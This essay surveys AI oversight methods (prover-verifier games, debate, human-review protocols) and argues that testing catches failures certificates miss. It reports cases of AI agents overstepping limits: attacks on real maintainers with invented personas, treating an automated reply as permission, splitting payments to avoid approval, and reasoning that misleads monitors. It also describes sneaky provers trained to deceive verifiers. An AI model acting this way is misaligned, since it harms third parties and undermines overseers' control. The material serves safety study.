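A program can check some parts of an argument, such as quotations. If a model claims that a story contains certain words, the quotation and its location are a perfect witness, but they are a much weaker witness for an answer based on those words. "The butler had the key" may be a genuine quotation, but the next sentence might be "He lost it the day before the murder."

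An opponent who has read the text can supply context that a selective quotation leaves out. In several experiments, judges answered questions about a text they couldn't see, and they did better after two models debated the answer than after consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Elasky and colleagues report that the advantage shrank when the judge could also read the text, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding the relevant passage. Zhang and colleagues report that many errors in consultancies with human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a study in which training models to debate made them quote more and made judges more accurate, while training them as consultants didn't improve accuracy.

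### Training the prover and the verifier together

The verifier for a self-proving model is a fixed program. In a prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, the verifier is a neural network that learns too. Training rewards the verifier for correct verdicts. In the version that Hammond and Adam-Day study, it rewards the prover whenever the verifier accepts, whether or not the claim is true. The verifier's loss, which training tries to reduce, is the sum of two worst cases:

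loss = highest chance of rejecting a true claim + highest chance of accepting a false claim

Hammond and Adam-Day call a prover and verifier a valid proof system if the verifier's maximum chance of rejecting a true claim and its maximum chance of accepting a false one, from any prover, add up to a loss of less than 1. A verifier that accepts everything has a loss of 0 + 1 = 1, and one that tosses a coin has a loss of ½ + ½ = 1, so neither qualifies. A judge who is right about 90% of claims but always accepts one particular false claim also fails, because the maximum chance of accepting a false claim is 1.

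They prove that if a problem has a valid proof system, a prover and verifier form one exactly when they are an approximate equilibrium of this game. The result holds when the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover then chooses its best response. If the prover committed first, the verifier would only have to handle that prover, and might accept bad arguments from another. In Anil's original game, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day show that, unless the players' strategies are restricted, an equilibrium of that game may not be a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium.

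The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the equilibrium. Ordinary training reduces the average error on a set of examples, while the theorem concerns the worst error on any input. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third network that searches for inputs on which the verifier does badly. Even then, the training methods they describe are only guaranteed to reach a local equilibrium, in which no player can gain by a small change of strategy.

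### Two experiments with trained verifiers

In Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment, small neural networks had to decide whether two graphs with about ten points each had the same structure. A weak verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers that could question a single prover learned to do the task almost perfectly. Verifiers in the one-message game, in debate and in a version with two cooperating provers didn't improve. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the task, since the verifier can't ask its question in the one-message game and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

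The second, more realistic experiment used Python programming problems. For each problem, the researchers took two human solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them. The median change was seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and the researchers trained both for eight rounds on conversations that had ended in a correct verdict. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains in accuracy, around 11%, came from the protocols in which the verifier could question one prover or two cooperating ones.

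The researchers also looked for recurring errors by running ten conversations about each test program and counting the programs on which the verifier was wrong all ten times. Most protocols had clearly fewer such programs than the verifier trained alone, and the version with two cooperating provers had the fewest.

But part of the benefit came from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone started out reluctant to accept programs, and training only on its correct verdicts made it more reluctant. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true answer during training, its accuracy rose a lot, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. This also reduced recurring errors under every protocol, especially debate. Neither experiment used the methods proposed for worst-case training, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the approach in its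 current form as a guarantee of safety.

### Solutions that people can check

A small model that checks solutions is useful mainly as a stand-in for a person. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether solutions written for a small model to check are also easier for people to check. The study used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers.

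The same prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its "helpful" role and of wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the provers so far. In the main example, the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training computation.

A comparison prover, trained only to get the right answer, scored well, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately after each round. By the end, those solutions were about as easy to check as the untrained model's and were correct much more often.

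The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot as training went on, but the human data come from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If the result holds, the training helps people check honest work but also produces a model that is better at deceiving them.

The verifiers became harder to fool, but the researchers could test this only by attacking them, and as with red-teaming, failed attacks don't prove a verifier sound. After the first round of training, newly trained sneaky provers never beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the last round or so.

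Training the prover to write legible solutions also made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the 2024 prover got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. They avoid this loss by using two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator turns its solution into one that a small verifier can check. Training rewards the translator for keeping the solver's answer but discourages it from making a wrong answer convincing.

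On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, the solver and translator together 56.9%, and a single prover trained by a method like the 2024 one 22.3%. The single prover had to write its solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may explain much of the difference. Their models were small and several years old, and they didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

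### Debate and the faulty step

An opponent can search for mistakes so that the judge doesn't have to. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single library call. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library the company runs, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

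In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit of ANDs and ORs, and Bob points to one he thinks is wrong. For example, Alice might claim that (1 AND 0) OR 0 equals 1, because 1 AND 0 equals 1. Bob points to the AND gate. The judge reads its two inputs and Alice's value for its output, and sees that she is wrong.

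If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one gate must have an output that doesn't follow from its inputs, so Bob always has something to point to. If all her values are right, any gate he names will pass. With s gates, it takes log₂ s bits to say which gate Bob means, and the judge then reads three more:

bits read = log₂ s + 3

For a billion gates, this is about 33 bits.

The result assumes that Bob can find the faulty gate, however much computation this takes, and that the judge never misjudges a gate. A fallible judge is a serious problem because one judgement settles the whole debate. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects one correct step in a million. In an argument with a billion steps, a dishonest Bob has about a thousand such steps to choose from. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing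 that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An opponent with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in debate experiments.

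In prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2025, the opponent, called the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that even the prover can't find it, the estimator can assign low probabilities to many subclaims, and the prover can't show that any one of those probabilities is wrong.

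An honest prover can win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. For example, an argument that requires 100 independent subclaims to all be true is unstable. If each is 99% likely instead of certain, the conclusion is only 37% likely. An argument that requires only 60 of the 100 to be true would hardly be affected.

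Whether or not the argument is stable, an honest estimator is guaranteed to win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. The protocol therefore rejects a true claim if every efficient argument for it is unstable. An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a related protocol for computations that depend on partly random judgements. One prover states the probability of each next step, and the other may stop the debate to dispute one of these probabilities. The judge then settles only that dispute, using repeated samples. Repeated samples average out random variation in people's answers, but they would not remove a bias the answers share.

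Other researchers are trying to do without the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives single-prover protocols for certain computations, including robust ones, roughly those that can tolerate some wrong intermediate answers. The verifier still needs a description of the computation, so these protocols don't help with tasks people don't know how to do.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports a small test in which the verifier restored the prover to a saved state before each question. For the largest computations, the verifier did less work than it would have alone, while the prover did about 60 times the work of a direct calculation. The computations were simple majority votes, which the verifier could have estimated by sampling, without a prover.

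### Debate in front of real judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 human judges, who chose between two statements about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. They also ran the experiment with language models as judges.

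| Judges and protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still a very poor verifier, since guessing would have been right half the time. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit extends to related questions that weren't debated, but the increase on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

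Group discussion did not reliably correct individual errors. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, a minority with the wrong answer gave way more often.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a model acting as judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a setup in which only the proposer defended the solution. Their score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

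In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after receiving a critique, treating it as testimony. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit.

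The evidence on training models through debate is also mixed. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another study, models trained through debate exploited their scorer less than models given ordinary training on feedback from a model.

### Human review as an interactive proof

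The model that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026 allows the human judge to make mistakes, whereas debate theory usually treats the human judgement as correct by definition. In their example, an organiser receives a conference schedule from a language model and wants to know whether the schedule has conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap", then repeatedly picks one at random and checks it against fixed records.

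If one of 100 requirements fails, a correctly executed check misses the problem with probability 0.99. This is the false-pass bound, q. The organiser might also misread the records, so the theory needs a second number, c, the lowest probability that the person carries out a check correctly. It assumes the worst about mistakes, which is that a botched check always passes. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

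1 − c(1 − q)

With c = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. The organiser rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit. A 5% limit requires 332 checks, since 0.991^332 is just under 0.05.

The organiser would probably give up long before then. There is also practically no guarantee that a true claim will be accepted, because that requires the model to respond adequately and the person to check correctly every time. Even with a perfect model, a person who is right on 90% of checks has a 0.9^332 chance of getting all 332 right, which is practically zero. The actual chance of accepting a good schedule may be much higher, since a misreading doesn't always cause a rejection, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

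The method works better when each check is likely to expose an error. To check that matrices A and B multiply to give C, the reviewer can choose a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C fails at least half the time. In one example, Zhang and colleagues allow at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim and a 10% chance of rejecting a true one. Five random checks meet both targets, with bounds of 3.3% and 8.9%. A full multiplication with the same total effort misses the first target, at 6.2%, because the reviewer is more likely to make a mistake during one long calculation.

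The figures for human effort and error in this example are assumptions. The full multiplication also meets both targets if Zhang and colleagues halve its assumed difficulty.

These guarantees don't require errors to be independent, but c has to hold after every possible conversation. A reviewer who always misreads one kind of entry has a c of zero for that entry, however good their average is. Researchers therefore can't obtain c from people's average success rate. Nobody has yet tested the protocol on people.

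Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with language models in both roles, though without the prescribed checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 difficult science questions. The answers Haiku accepted unchanged were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On a harder test, Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged (32.1%) than of its right ones (25.0%).

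### When the prover is more persuasive than an expert

In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. Haiku, the verifier, accepted the answer in 6.1% of cases, or 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence. The difference could be due to chance, and a prover trained to deceive might succeed much more often.

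People may face more persuasive provers than these. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans. This is consistent with the theorems, which count only passed checks, but it makes a high value of c harder to justify, because c must hold even against a prover that presents accurate information in a way that makes the check harder. A prover has much more room to persuade when the checker must decide whether an inference is reasonable than when the checker compares two times in a timetable.

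Debate relies on a persuasive opponent to counter a persuasive liar. This works only if the truth is easier to defend than a lie, and results from panels of similar judges suggest that sometimes it isn't. A consultancy, or an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, has no opponent.

### Grading the answer alone

In blind grading, the grader sees only the question and the answer, so the prover can't use an argument to persuade the grader, though it can still write in a style the grader likes. Blind grading also avoids the loss of accuracy that came with training models to write legible solutions.

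Blind grading works well for estimating averages. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and accepts 74% of a model's answers. If the model's accuracy is a, then 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.74, so a is 80%. This works even if the grader's errors recur, as long as its two error rates are the same for these answers as for the ones used to measure them. The rates may differ if the model's training rewarded it for pleasing this grader.

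The same grader is less useful to someone who needs one answer, because about 3% of the answers it accepts are wrong and 31% of those it rejects are right, and the user can't tell which. An argument may help, but a one-sided defence can be worse than no argument. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, such a defence made judges more likely to agree with the proposer whether or not the solution was right. Adding a critic to the successful pairs cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how many right ones it rejected.

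Carro and colleagues note that when the debaters have no information hidden from the judge, debate doesn't consistently beat a judge who answers the question directly. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing, before anyone relies on a critic, whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does alone and whether the judge checks what the critic says. The first part of the test requires questions with known answers.

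## What testing finds that certificates miss

A developer with a sound certificate might argue that testing has nothing to add. The argument needs three premises:

1. The specification captures the harm that people want to prevent.
2. The certified system and conditions are the ones in use.
3. Whoever wrote the specification foresaw the failures that matter.

If all three hold, the system is safe in the respect that matters. Soundness doesn't help establish any of them, because a true claim can still be too narrow or be about the wrong system.

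### Five payments under the limit

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, but a director has to approve any payment above £10,000. The bank demands a certificate with every payment, of the kind Gabbay proposed, proving that the amount is within the limit or that a director approved it. An invoice for £45,000 arrives. The director hasn't replied and the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries, so the agent makes five payments of £9,000. All five certificates are valid because each payment is under £10,000, but the company has spent £45,000 without a director's approval.

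The company could tighten the policy so that payments to one supplier can't exceed £10,000 in any 30 days without approval. A proof can cover a whole ledger as well as a single amount, so the second payment of £9,000 would now fail. But the policy would also unintentionally block the fourth payment to a caterer who charges £3,000 a week. The agent could still get round the rule by paying £9,000 every 31 days, or by asking the supplier to bill through several related companies.

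Legislators have had the same problem. American law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and makes it an offence to break up a transaction in order to avoid the report. The offence depends on purpose, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday because that is what the shop took that week has done nothing wrong. A formula that contains only amounts, dates and account numbers can't distinguish the shopkeeper from someone who is evading the rule. To forbid evasion itself, the company would need an exact definition of the agent's real reason for a payment, and there is no agreed definition for a neural network.

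A tester could build a simulated company, send the agent the £45,000 invoice, withhold the director's reply and see what payments the agent makes. The tester doesn't have to think of payment-splitting beforehand, since anyone who reads the list of payments will notice five of £9,000 to one supplier on the same day. But an automatic scorer that counts payments above £10,000 would find none, and the agent would pass. The test works better than the certificate only if someone looks at what the agent did and recognises a harm that no rule described.

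The test doesn't stop the agent from doing the same thing to a real company. But once a tester has found the trick, the company can add a clause forbidding it, and the bank will refuse every payment that breaks the clause.

### Loopholes in verification research

Overlooking payment-splitting could be an isolated mistake by whoever wrote the policy, but Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that verification research has a more general problem. They examine cryptographic and statistical methods for checking AI companies' claims when outsiders have limited access. To use these methods, a researcher must first turn a governance problem into something a computer can represent. For example, "this company tests its models responsibly" might become "the model with this fingerprint scored 92% on this dataset".

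Paris and colleagues argue that researchers make this translation from shared assumptions they haven't examined, and that the methods therefore contain systematic fallacies. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and people then trust the verification too much. Paris and colleagues want researchers to work with other disciplines and develop non-technical checks alongside technical ones.

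If mistakes in specifications have a common cause, closing a loophole in one protocol won't prevent similar ones in the next. A certificate can also help a dishonest company, because proof of a modest claim may make the company's larger claims sound more credible.

People who build these protocols often acknowledge their limits. Couteau and colleagues, for instance, warned that generated audit data tends to represent minorities poorly. In *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, the blogger projectvail lists verifiability and accuracy as separate requirements, but also writes that a proof of which model produced an output lets users base important decisions on that output. This is true only if the model is also accurate, a condition a reader could easily miss.

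A better defence is that a formal specification is open to criticism. Anyone who reads "each payment must be at most £10,000" can ask what happens if there are two payments. A company's assurance that its agent is careful with money is much harder to criticise because it states no specific limit. This defence assumes that the company publishes the specification and somebody competent reads it.

### The certified part and the whole system

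Even a perfect payment policy covers only payments that the agent makes itself. If the agent can also send email, it might persuade a clerk in the accounts department to pay the £45,000, and the bank would never ask for a certificate. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole system or organisation. They add that a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally.

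Cryptographic proofs can detect model substitution, but the certified model may still be unsuitable for a new task. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with management consultants. AI improved their work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Konrad and colleagues conclude that regulators should authorise a particular use of a model rather than the model in general. Similarly, a certificate of average performance covers one distribution of tasks, and the next task may come from another.

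Evaluators can test under the wrong conditions too. They often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so their results describe a system that ordinary customers never use.

### An incident that nobody had specified

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents real internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity.

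AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten of the 122 runs, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions did real-world harm.

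Before July, a cautious evaluator might well have asked for a proof that no agent broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. That claim would have been true of all 122 runs. No agent tried to break out, and none needed to, because AISI had given them internet access. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had previously thought it unclear whether such instructions were necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend.

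Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets, but AISI reports that it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. Willison has a point, because AISI could have prevented much of this behaviour without predicting it. If the network had allowed connections only to approved sites, an agent couldn't have contacted strangers on other sites, whatever it planned to tell them. Proof-carrying code likewise stops every attack that requires a program to access memory outside its own, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

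A specification doesn't have to list every failure, but whoever writes it still has to know which routes to block. GitHub, where the agent submitted its malicious code, is also an obvious place to download tools, so a list of approved sites would probably have included it. AISI would then have needed another rule that let agents download files but not post anything.

The exercise's scoring didn't reveal the incident because it only recorded whether an agent had found the data. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving one of the machines, and the staff running the exercise then read what the agent had been doing. AISI acknowledges that this monitoring wasn't designed for evaluations, and it is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

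### Measuring a failure after its discovery

After an AI does something unexpected, researchers can test for similar behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI measured how often the model would do something similar. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, written by a language model, in which an agent faces a difficult cybersecurity challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and the agent seems to have internet access by accident. Other language models simulated the results of the agent's actions, so it couldn't reach any real system. Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run and the cyber classifiers switched off.

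Souly and colleagues counted a run as a complete attack if the agent tried to deliver malicious code to a software project outside the exercise, which nobody had asked it to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports complete attacks in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached the turn limit before an attack was complete, so the rates may be higher for agents that have more time.

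The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early tests, the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of runs with attacks on outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. If the runs were independent, 4 of 49 would be consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 20%, but the uncertainty is probably greater because the runs came from only ten scenarios.

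In the same ten scenarios, with the original instructions, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, which the two older models never did. No human was there to answer, so the software always replied, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In 44% of runs, Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. If an agent's policy allowed actions outside the agreed targets only after a reply from the operator, a proof that a reply had arrived would be valid here, although nobody had approved anything.

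### Agents that think the world is simulated

Souly and colleagues name simulation awareness as the main limitation of their results. Astra often noticed signs that its surroundings weren't real, and may have attacked partly for that reason. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra would do this to real people.

The July incident makes it harder to dismiss such results, because Mythos 5 had described the real people it was targeting as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this belief mattered. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue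 in a simulation. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, because only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

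A questionnaire would have made these models look much safer than they were. Their written reasoning could also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it once concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Anthropic judged that its own monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

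Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model mentions being in one. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in this experiment, but its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test, which the researchers think may explain part of the improvement.

### Failures that have not happened yet

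The Astra evaluation worked because AISI already knew what to look for. Help Net Security quotes AISI as acknowledging that a full assessment also requires spotting failures that no earlier model has shown, which AISI calls "an urgent and open technical question". OpenAI likewise warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

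A test that specifies only the outcome can reveal methods the tester did not foresee. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that the models found routes it had not intentionally placed there. A certificate that every known route was closed would have missed those routes.

 

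Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error in this test gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The successful runs still prove that routes existed from that starting point, but not that the models could have broken in from outside.

### The case for judging systems by their behaviour

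Shen (2022) argued in *Trust in AI* that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while understanding its internal workings is neither. On this view, a user has a "contract" with the model, consisting of some tasks, a distribution of inputs and a standard of success. Trust is the user's estimate of the probability that the model will meet the standard. The user can measure this probability directly by running the model on plenty of realistic inputs. Doctors similarly rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

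Shen's "behavior certificates" include mathematical proofs as well as test results, so the argument is less opposed to proofs than it sounds. Shen also mostly sets aside distrust of the people behind the model, the problem that witnesses are meant to solve.

Shen treats a model as a fixed function that anyone can rerun on the same input. This suits a classifier better than an agent on the open internet, whose input includes other people's replies. To replay the July incident, AISI had to simulate the maintainer. Running a model at will is also not enough in practice if the model has a trigger too rare for any feasible number of tests to find.

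Konrad and colleagues also reject the demand that people understand a model's internals before using it. Society lets surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, but it requires examinations, monitors results and can withdraw their licences. Konrad and colleagues propose six similar requirements for each use of an AI system: a defined field of use, independent checks, monitoring, somebody accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. If one is missing, strength in the others can't make up for it.

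They call behavioural tests necessary but insufficient evidence, and accept formal proofs as decisive only within the formal system concerned. A perfect certificate for the payment agent would help with the independent checks, but the company would still need to monitor the agent and be able to switch it off.

### What an outsider can confirm

Testing is practical because anyone with access to a system's interface can do it, without the owner's cooperation or a formal definition of harm. The Astra evaluation did need OpenAI's cooperation, however, because AISI tested the model before its release, with the classifiers off and with access to its full reasoning.

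Outsiders can't easily check the result. To check a transcript by rerunning the model, a sceptic would need the same version of Astra without its safeguards, and the models that simulated its surroundings. Otherwise they have to trust AISI about which model it tested, how it scored the runs and whether it reported all of them. Brundage and colleagues note that public information about evaluations rarely shows the exact conditions, or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

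Cryptography could remove some of this dependence. If OpenAI had committed to Astra's weights and proved that each reply came from them, readers could confirm which model produced the transcripts. AISI could also commit to its scenarios and the number of runs beforehand, which would make it harder to leave out inconvenient results. Readers would still have to judge whether the scenarios were realistic and the scoring was fair.

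AISI is sharing its transcripts from the July incident with METR, which will review them independently. Only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic have worked with the unredacted versions, so most people will have to rely on METR's account of what they contain.
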